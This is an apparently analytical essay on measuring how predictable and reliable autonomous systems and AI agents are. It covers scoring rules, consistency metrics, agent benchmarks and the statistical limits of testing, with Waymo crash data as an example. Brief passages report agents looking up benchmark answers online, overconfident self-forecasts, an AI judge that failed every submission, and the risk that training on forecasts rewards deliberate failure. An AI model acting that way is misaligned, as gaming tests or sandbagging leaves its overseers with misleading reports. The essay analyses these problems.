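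The right forecaster depends on the purpose of the rule. The ICRC's proposed treaty language refers to the user, who decides whether to activate the weapon. For liability after an accident, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests asking whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. A maker that never built a statistical model could then be liable for a failure that such a model would have forecast. The paper also lists the system itself as a possible forecaster, since many learned systems can output a confidence estimate for an answer.

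Asking people whether a system feels predictable is a poor test of how well they can predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 online workers how a program had labelled 20 invented restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Half of the labels were wrong, in ways that revealed the program's quirks, such as its trouble with negation. The workers then predicted how the program would label new sentences. The 50 workers who saw a version with added randomness made significantly worse predictions than those who saw the version without it, but did not rate the program as any less predictable.

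The format of the program's explanations had the reverse effect. Some participants saw each word's contribution to a label as a heat map, and others saw it as a bar chart. The heat maps made the program feel more predictable, but the researchers found no effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. Participants who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well. Higher ratings of predictability went with moderately better predictions once the analysis allowed for trust and other factors, but the simple correlation between the two was close to zero.

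Everyone has their own opinion of whether a review is positive, and the researchers suspect that participants mistook that opinion for knowledge of the program. Soldiers and safety drivers could easily make the same mistake, since they have their own idea of what a target or a hazard looks like. To find out whether users can predict what a weapon will do, a reviewer should therefore have them write down a forecast before each trial, then compare the forecasts with the results.

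### Unavoidable and useful unpredictability

Holland Michel argues that all autonomous systems have some "inherent operational unpredictability", because their purpose is to handle situations that their operators cannot anticipate. If so, a rule requiring people to foresee every action would ban all autonomous systems. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into tunnels, and even of a fully deterministic program, since nobody knows what either will encounter. He would instead ask whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs.

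Wood's question is a fairer test of the tunnel drone, but a landmine passes it, since anyone can say what a landmine will do when a person steps on it. Knowing how a machine would respond to each situation is enough only if the user also knows which situations will arise, or if the response would be acceptable in all of them.

Some argue that unpredictability can be an advantage. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, considers a swarm whose drones coordinate in ways that nobody can foresee. Such a swarm is harder to defend against, so it may achieve its overall objective more reliably. Whether it counts as predictable then depends on whether a reviewer assesses individual drones or the whole swarm. In civilian life, people use language models partly for text they could not have written themselves, and they would gain little from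 a model whose every sentence they could foresee.

Trusilo offers no measurements, and his argument covers only success against the enemy. A swarm that destroys its target on 99 missions out of 100 could still hit a bus on the way, and the success rate would not reflect that. The advantage he describes also comes from being unpredictable to the enemy, which does not require being unpredictable to the commander. For example, a convoy commander can choose tomorrow's route at random and keep it secret, so the enemy cannot predict it but the commander can still check whether it passes any schools.

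A more general reply is that the law doesn't require anyone to foresee each action, as long as the effects stay within acceptable bounds. In his Lieber Institute essay, Boothby asks whether an attack is lawful if nobody can predict its outcome or determine "with acceptable reliability" whether it complies with the rule of proportionality. The draft text from Geneva refers to effects that people can anticipate and limit. On this reading, nobody has to foresee which way the tunnel drone will turn or whom the airport gate will pick.

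The reply works less well when a single action is itself a serious effect. A wrong turn in a tunnel causes a delay of a few minutes. An army cannot treat a weapon's choice of target as an internal detail in the same way, because a wrong strike kills people. It can bound the effects by using the weapon only where every object that could trigger it is a lawful target and there are no civilians nearby. In a city, the army may be unable to set such a bound, and would then have to judge the weapon by how often it chooses wrongly.

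### Properties that a threshold could use

A rule could set a threshold for three properties from these cases: bounded effects, failure rate and forecast accuracy. It could also require determinism, which is easy to test by giving a system the same input twice, but the drone in the wood would pass that test. Explainability is harder to turn into a number. Boothby suggests measuring how opaque a system is and mentions a scale from zero to ten for trustworthiness, but he does not say how a tester would assign a score.

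A bound on effects limits the harm a system can do, whatever its policy chooses. For instance, lowering a shuttle's top speed from 30 to 15 kilometres an hour cuts the maximum energy it can carry into a collision by three-quarters. If a separate speed limiter enforces the cap, an inspector can examine the limiter without having to understand the policy. But a system usually has to be able to do some harm to be useful. Even at 15 kilometres an hour, the shuttle can injure a pedestrian.

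For the harm that remains possible, a regulator can set a maximum failure rate. *What is predictability for real-time systems?* proposes a similar division for computers that must finish tasks by a deadline in changing conditions. It calls for a 100% guarantee that critical tasks will meet their deadlines and a statistical assessment of the system's overall performance. A designer of a learned system could reserve guarantees for a few simple limits, such as speed or access to files, and use statistics for the rest.

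A regulator setting a threshold for forecast accuracy would have to specify who makes the forecast, what information they have and how far ahead they must predict. The threshold would suit a system like car A, whose operator can avoid failures by predicting them. It would have to be paired with a limit on failures, because a system that always fails is easy to forecast. The regulator would also need a way to score probabilities, because one failed trip does not show that a forecast of a 90% chance of success was bad.

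## Scores for how well an agent's behaviour can be forecast

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared error over many forecasts, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If the shuttle's operator gives a trip a 90% chance of success, the squared error is 0.01 if the trip succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If such trips succeed 90% of the time, an operator who forecasts 90% will average 0.09, one who forecasts 100% will average 0.10, and one who forecasts 50% will average 0.25. No forecast does better than the true rate, so the operator gains nothing by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property a "proper scoring rule".

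The Brier score combines two abilities that a regulator may want to measure separately. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of forecast events that happened. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If events forecast at about 90% happen only 55% of the time, the gap in that bin is 35 percentage points.

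The other ability is discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. Every success is paired with every failure, and the score is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An operator who forecasts 90% for every trip on a route where 90% succeed is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.5 on discrimination, and cannot tell which trips to cancel.

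*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies all three measures to language-model agents' forecasts of their own success. It subtracts the Brier and calibration errors from one so that higher is better, and the scores below follow this convention.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same outcome when it repeats the same task, so measuring it requires no forecast. The tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

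Four imaginary agents show what the scores capture:

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every task and forecasts 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Succeeds at random half the time and forecasts 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always solves the same half of the tasks and forecasts 50% for all | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
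| Always solves the same half and knows which half | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that fails every task gets a perfect score on every measure except discrimination, which is undefined because there are no successes to pair with its failures. The agent that succeeds at random is more useful but scores zero on consistency. The last agent is the easiest to use safely, since its operator can give it only the tasks it will solve, but its consistency and calibration are no better than those of the agent that always fails.

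The random agent's score of zero assumes a large number of runs. With five runs, *p* cannot be exactly one half, and the agent's score would average about 0.2. With one run, every agent scores 1. A rule that used this measure would have to fix the number of runs, because a developer could otherwise raise the score by running the agent fewer times.

A regulator that adopted "outcome consistency" by name would need to specify the version, because the formula has changed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version contained a statistical mistake that gave zero to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. A task that an agent solved four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers corrected the mistake after four readers reported it, but the university's *Methodology* page still gives the older formula.

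Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. These measures matter to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did or a company that has to budget for it, but less to a customer, who mainly wants to avoid being refused a refund that someone with the same claim got.

### The entropy rate of a policy's path

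A robot or a car moves continuously and may have no separate tasks to repeat. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, instead score how hard it is to predict the next point on its path. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a system in state *x* moves next to state *y*, the uncertainty at *x* is −Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log *P*(*x*, *y*), summed over every possible next state. The entropy rate is the long-run average of this uncertainty over the states the system visits. A robot that turns left or right with equal probability at every junction has an entropy rate of one bit per junction. The rate falls to about 0.47 bits if the robot turns left 90% of the time, and to zero if it always turns left.

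The researchers trained policies to maximise their usual reward minus a multiple of the entropy rate. On a simulated highway, the resulting cars drove about 10% more slowly than cars trained with a standard method and stopped overtaking. At a simulated roundabout, they kept a constant high speed because this got them out of the roundabout, the main source of complexity, sooner. Both kinds of driving are easier to forecast, but the high speed at the roundabout would not make pedestrians safer.

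A regulator would struggle to set a limit on this score. Position and speed are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. The researchers estimate the entropy from the logarithm of a prediction model's squared error, so measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres would add about 9.2 to the result without any change in the driving. The result would also fall with a better prediction model and probably rise in heavier traffic. The score is more useful for comparing two policies on the same road, with the same units and prediction model. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that a lower entropy rate is always desirable. They note that avoiding high-entropy behaviour can prevent a system from learning the best way to do a task.

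### Whether reliability rose with capability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

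Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, so the scores may overstate how consistent the agents would be in ordinary use. They also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score averages consistency, the Brier score and robustness, which is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps under these disturbances.

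The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents still performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

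Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. An airline could have estimated roughly how often most of these agents fail, but could not have used their confidence to choose which refunds to check.

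Whether a difference in reliability is small depends on the scale, however. In the Tracker's figures, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9, so the more accurate agents were generally more reliable. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most reliable one solved 74.6% and scored 0.87. That rise is modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but it cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. In *New Paper*, an article about the February 2026 preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They reject it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

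Some of the correlation also comes from the formulas, even though the researchers designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its score just by solving more tasks. Among the 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.9 for the Brier score but only about 0.4 for outcome consistency. Outcome consistency comes closer to measuring something separate from accuracy, but an agent can score high on it while failing most tasks. The agent that solved 16.7% of tasks had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, and because it solved so few, most of that must be consistent failure.

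### Newer agents

Tests of later models have not repeated the whole Princeton protocol, so they cannot extend its trend, but they show that agents are still inconsistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) gave agents programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one that has to act on the first attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

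An agent's total score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different outcome the second time. Over three rounds, it passed 85.5% of tasks on average and 78.2% in all three. A regulator who compared only the total scores in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* would have judged Claude Fable 5.1 the steadiest model, but its results on individual tasks were the least consistent in the test.

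Accuracy on a single run is a fairly good guide to which agents are the most consistent, but a much worse guide to how often an agent will repeat a success. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents in a game engine, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between success on one attempt and success on all five. But the success rate fell by about 31 percentage points when the agent had to succeed on all five attempts instead of any one. The rankings can also differ. On short coding tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate than GPT-5.4 on single attempts but solved more tasks on all five.

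A model can be consistent in one behaviour and erratic in another. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 pairs of problems, each with one solvable problem and one that a flaw made impossible. Claude Opus 5 solved 29 of the solvable problems in one run and 28 in another. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed ones in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later one. Anyone who certified its ability to spot impossible problems after the first three runs would have greatly overestimated its later score.

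Consistency scores can also miss a large drop in performance. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions that contain added hazards. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. Thirteen models attempted each task four times, and for all of them, more of the drop came from tasks they could no longer solve on any attempt than from tasks they now solved only sometimes. An agent that fails a task every time gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always solves it.

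### Forecasting individual failures

An operator who knew which tasks an agent would fail could give those tasks to a person. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes forecasting "validity indicators", such as whether an output will be correct or safe, instead of the output itself. People often base such forecasts on how hard they think a task is. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this did not work well for the language models of the time. The models did better on tasks that people found easy, but no level of difficulty was low enough to rule out errors. Newer models were also less likely than older ones to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which human checkers frequently missed.

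Those models are now several generations old, and researchers now mostly ask the agent itself for a forecast. These forecasts have been poor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. Forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Rabanser and colleagues asked only afterwards, so they may have underestimated how well some agents can tell their successes from their failures.

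*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that letting agents reason more had almost no effect on how much they overestimated their results, but giving them more information about the task reduced the overestimation.

Researchers disagree about whether agents are worse at ranking tasks by likely success or at giving accurate probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was useful for ranking tasks but too high to treat as a probability. Rabanser and colleagues found nearly the reverse in recent models, with better calibration but little progress in ranking on GAIA. The two teams used different tasks and different ways of asking for confidence, so a score from one test may not carry over to another. If only calibration is poor, it is easy to correct. For example, if forecasts of 90% come true 55% of the time, a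 tester can relabel them as 55%, as long as the tasks in service resemble those in the test.

A developer can also train a separate model to forecast the agent's errors. One method rates each task's demands, such as how much specialist knowledge or how many steps it requires, and the separate model learns from past results which demands tend to make the agent fail. The operator can then foresee likely failures before the agent starts. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead use a simple model that estimates whether the agent succeeded from the full record of its actions. It beat other methods on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. But the record exists only once the agent has acted, so the estimate can help a company decide whether to accept a piece of code, though it can't stop a payment that the agent has already sent.

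Another option is to train the agent to forecast better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses proper scoring rules to reward an agent for stating the probability that its whole attempt will succeed. This is risky because such rules make honest forecasting the best strategy only for a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome, and the agent can. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts failure has a Brier error of zero, while one that honestly reports a 50% chance of success has an error of 0.25. If the reward for good forecasts outweighed the reward for doing the task, training would favour deliberate failure.

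### Using the scores in a rule

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised. Researchers at Princeton University have urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to include reliability in its guidance on testing AI. The researchers also warn that developers can game the metrics. If a rule let an agent issue refunds only when it scored at least 0.9 on both consistency and calibration, an agent that fails every task could still qualify.

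A developer could raise an agent's consistency and calibration scores without preventing a single wrong refund. To improve consistency, it could store the agent's first answer to each request and return that answer whenever the request was repeated word for word. To improve calibration, it could replace the agent's own forecasts with its average success rate for every task. If the developer chose the test tasks, it could also add some that the agent always passes. Agents sometimes find shortcuts on their own. The Princeton team discovered that agents on GAIA were looking up the answers in online copies of the benchmark, and had to block those sites.

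A system can also be highly consistent because it rejects everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI models to judge research submissions, and ran each judge four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra passed no submission on the main criteria, which partly explains its perfect agreement on the later decisions. The study therefore also compared GPT-6 Astra's judgements with criticisms from human experts.

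One remedy is to replace outcome consistency with the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this figure, which is zero for an agent that always fails. The measure is demanding, since an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of solving it five times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues propose tests that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data and new wording, to stop developers from storing answers. A regulator could also choose the tasks itself and keep them secret until the test.

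If an agent can hand difficult cases to a person, a rule limiting its errors would also have to require a minimum share of completed work. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains. That is sensible for a single case, but an agent that abstained from everything would then have a perfect record. The rule might, for example, require the agent to handle at least 700 of every 1,000 refund requests itself and get no more than seven of those wrong. An agent with good discrimination could meet this limit by handing over the cases it is likely to fail, even if it would have made 50 mistakes on the full thousand. An agent that reported the same confidence for every request couldn't use its confidence to pick out those cases, so it would have to be accurate enough to meet the limit without doing so.

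Such a rule limits the failures that reach customers and lets the developer decide how good the agent's forecasts need to be. Regulators could still set a separate threshold for consistency where unequal treatment is itself the harm, as when an airline owes the same answer to everyone with the same claim. None of these scores can replace a limit on the damage from a failure. The Brier score, for example, penalises an agent equally for putting a file in the wrong folder and for deleting it, if its confidence was the same.

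For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately instead of including it in their overall average, and they suggest treating it as a hard constraint. A language model judges how serious each violation was. Recent models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. But five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks make only 130 runs. If an agent did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, there would be about a 1% chance of seeing it in that many runs.

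## Why testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

If a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e raised to the power −*np* when *p* is small. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* must be about 3.

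For the shuttle's 10,000 clean hours, that is three failures per 10,000 hours, the same one per 3,300 as before. To meet the town's limit of one collision per 4,000 hours, the maker would need 12,000 clean hours. A limit ten times stricter needs a test ten times longer:

| Limit: one failure per | Clean hours needed at 95% confidence | Time for one shuttle running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 hours | 12,000 | 1.4 years |
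| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aviation regulators apply the requirement in the last row to catastrophic failures of airliner systems. It is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

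A test that allows no collisions is the shortest way to show that a system meets a limit, but many systems that meet the limit would fail it. A shuttle that collides once per 8,000 hours does so half as often as the town allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 12,000 hours without a collision. A test of about 78,000 hours that allowed up to 12 collisions would give the same 95% confidence and pass that shuttle about 82% of the time. The town also has to stop the maker from restarting the test after each collision. A shuttle exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 12,000-hour test, so a maker with unlimited attempts would pass after about 20 tries on average.

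### Clean hours and the hours to come

Two papers from 1993 argue that no realistic amount of testing can demonstrate such low rates for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, rely on four premises:

1. If a safety assessment puts numbers on its other risks, it must put one on software too, and somebody must demonstrate that the software meets it.
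2. Software fails because of faults in its design, and a fault causes a failure only in particular circumstances. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise, so a claim about reliability has to be a probability.
3. A period without failure justifies confidence only about a further period of similar length.
4. Other evidence, such as the developer's past record or a mathematical proof, does not add enough to make up the difference.

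They conclude that a developer who achieved a failure rate of one per billion hours would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

A regulator who wants a numerical threshold has already accepted the first premise, though some engineers reject it because they think assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-deception.

The third premise comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer has no other knowledge and treats every possible rate λ as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, each rate gets a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a system with that rate would run that long without failing. Averaging over the rates with these weights gives a chance of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that the system will run another *s* hours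 without failing, which is one half when *s* equals *t*. The shuttle would have a 91% chance of avoiding a collision for its next 1,000 hours, an even chance for the next 10,000, and a 1% chance for the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally plausible is a strange way to model ignorance. They also consider an observer who has real beliefs about a system and wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

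An observer who thought the system was either excellent or terrible would learn much more, because 1,000 hours without a failure would rule out "terrible". But the test can barely distinguish one failure per 10,000 hours from one per million, since a system with the first rate would pass 90% of the time and a system with the second would pass 99.9% of the time. The observer therefore needs some other reason to dismiss the rates between excellent and terrible.

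The fourth premise is about where such a reason could come from. Suppose a company's last eight products all met their target. For an observer who knows nothing else about the company's methods, the chance that the ninth will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 90% for *n* = 8. This calculation assumes that the ninth product resembles the other eight. A proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combined evidence supports a stronger claim than any single source, but they expect the gain to be modest.

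### Extrapolating from repairs

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. They assume that life-critical systems need a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Testing the finished system directly takes too long. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. The two remaining shortcuts are to extrapolate from the history of repairs or to combine several versions of the software, but Butler and Finelli argue that both would still require the same infeasible testing.

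The first shortcut is to use a reliability-growth model. Engineers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. The model fits a curve to the program's improvement so far and extends it to estimate the reliability of the latest version, including the effect of the last repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on fewer than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

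Repairs have diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that in a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing one such fault hardly changes the failure rate, but a program with thousands of them can still fail often.

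The last repair is a more serious problem for safety because it may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record does not limit how bad that fault could be. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair. If the shuttle had hit a bollard after 9,000 hours and the maker had then retrained it, only the last 1,000 hours would count, and the bound would be one failure per 330 hours.

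Reliability growth models fit learned policies even less well. They assume that a program contains separate faults, which engineers remove one at a time. Retraining a neural network to recognise bollards may change how it responds to cyclists, so its maker has less reason to expect the trend in its failure rate to continue.

### Independently written versions

The second shortcut copies a method that works for hardware. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 90 million hours. Testers could estimate each version's error rate in a feasible time and calculate the system's failure rate from those estimates.

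The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the same three versions could, in the worst case, fail together about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that teams make similar mistakes. Versions can also fail together without shared mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others.

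The same would happen with learned policies. Suppose two separately trained policies each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and all the misses occur in the 1% of encounters with low sun, where each policy misses one pedestrian in ten. Even if their misses are independent within those encounters, both policies will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, whereas multiplying their overall rates would give once in a million. Two policies trained on the same recordings would probably miss the same pedestrian even more often.

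A backup is useful, but its benefit has to be measured, and joint failures are too rare for testers to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Someone who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

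Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testers could demonstrate the required reliability in 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to check. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it on a set of inputs takes about as long as receiving them in service. Other methods shorten a test by choosing the cases most likely to fail, but testers must already know something about where the failures are.

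### Road deaths and Waymo's 271 million miles

Driving shows how much depends on the kind of failure, because deaths are so much rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, used the rates for US drivers in 2013 as benchmarks:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
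|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Both calculations use 95% confidence. The last column allows for crashes during the test and gives an 80% chance of showing that a car is 20% safer if it really is. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test-driving cars before release.

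In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) questions the assumption of a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles that RAND says are needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would already be in ordinary use, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

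*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises *Driving to Safety* for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million miles, because RAND used an exact formula for tests with no deaths. It also matters little for showing a 20% improvement, since a test long enough to do that would include dozens of deaths. It matters more for a car far safer than human drivers, whose test might include only one or two deaths.

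When RAND published the report, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's robotaxis, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,030 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

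Waymo's data hub also shows 55 fewer crashes with a "serious injury or worse" than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where 58 were expected. Three is a small count, but its 95% upper bound is only 7.8, so if the benchmark is right, Waymo's rate of such crashes is less than one-seventh of the human rate.

The same record is too short to demonstrate that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If there had been no deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.10, slightly above the human rate. With one death, it would be 1.75. Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show which bound applies.

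It is reasonable to infer that a company with 95% fewer serious crashes also has fewer deaths, but this assumes that the same share of serious crashes is fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a policy avoided most ordinary collisions but had a rare fault that made it fail to brake at speed.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human benchmark. RAND's rate covers all US roads and vehicles, including motorways and motorcycles, whereas analysts caution that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers have a lower death rate on those roads, Waymo would need more miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) argues that Waymo is probably even safer than its figures suggest, because an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported.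 This holds only if Waymo's benchmark does not already correct for unreported crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

The injury claim would hold even under Littlewood's rule of starting again after every change. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so its fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. If Waymo had released new software in April, human drivers would still have had about 190 injury crashes over those 50 million miles, enough for a comparison. For deaths, 50 million miles without one would give an upper bound of about six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

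Even this fleet has driven far too little to demonstrate aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. At 25 miles an hour, its 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion failure-free hours required.

### Starting from a justified belief

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have tested its parts, run it in simulation and driven it on closed tracks. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agrees with RAND's conclusion about mileage alone, but thinks it more realistic to ask how much road driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

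With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can answer that question without describing a belief about every possible failure rate. The method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, needs only one statement of belief, such as 99% confidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

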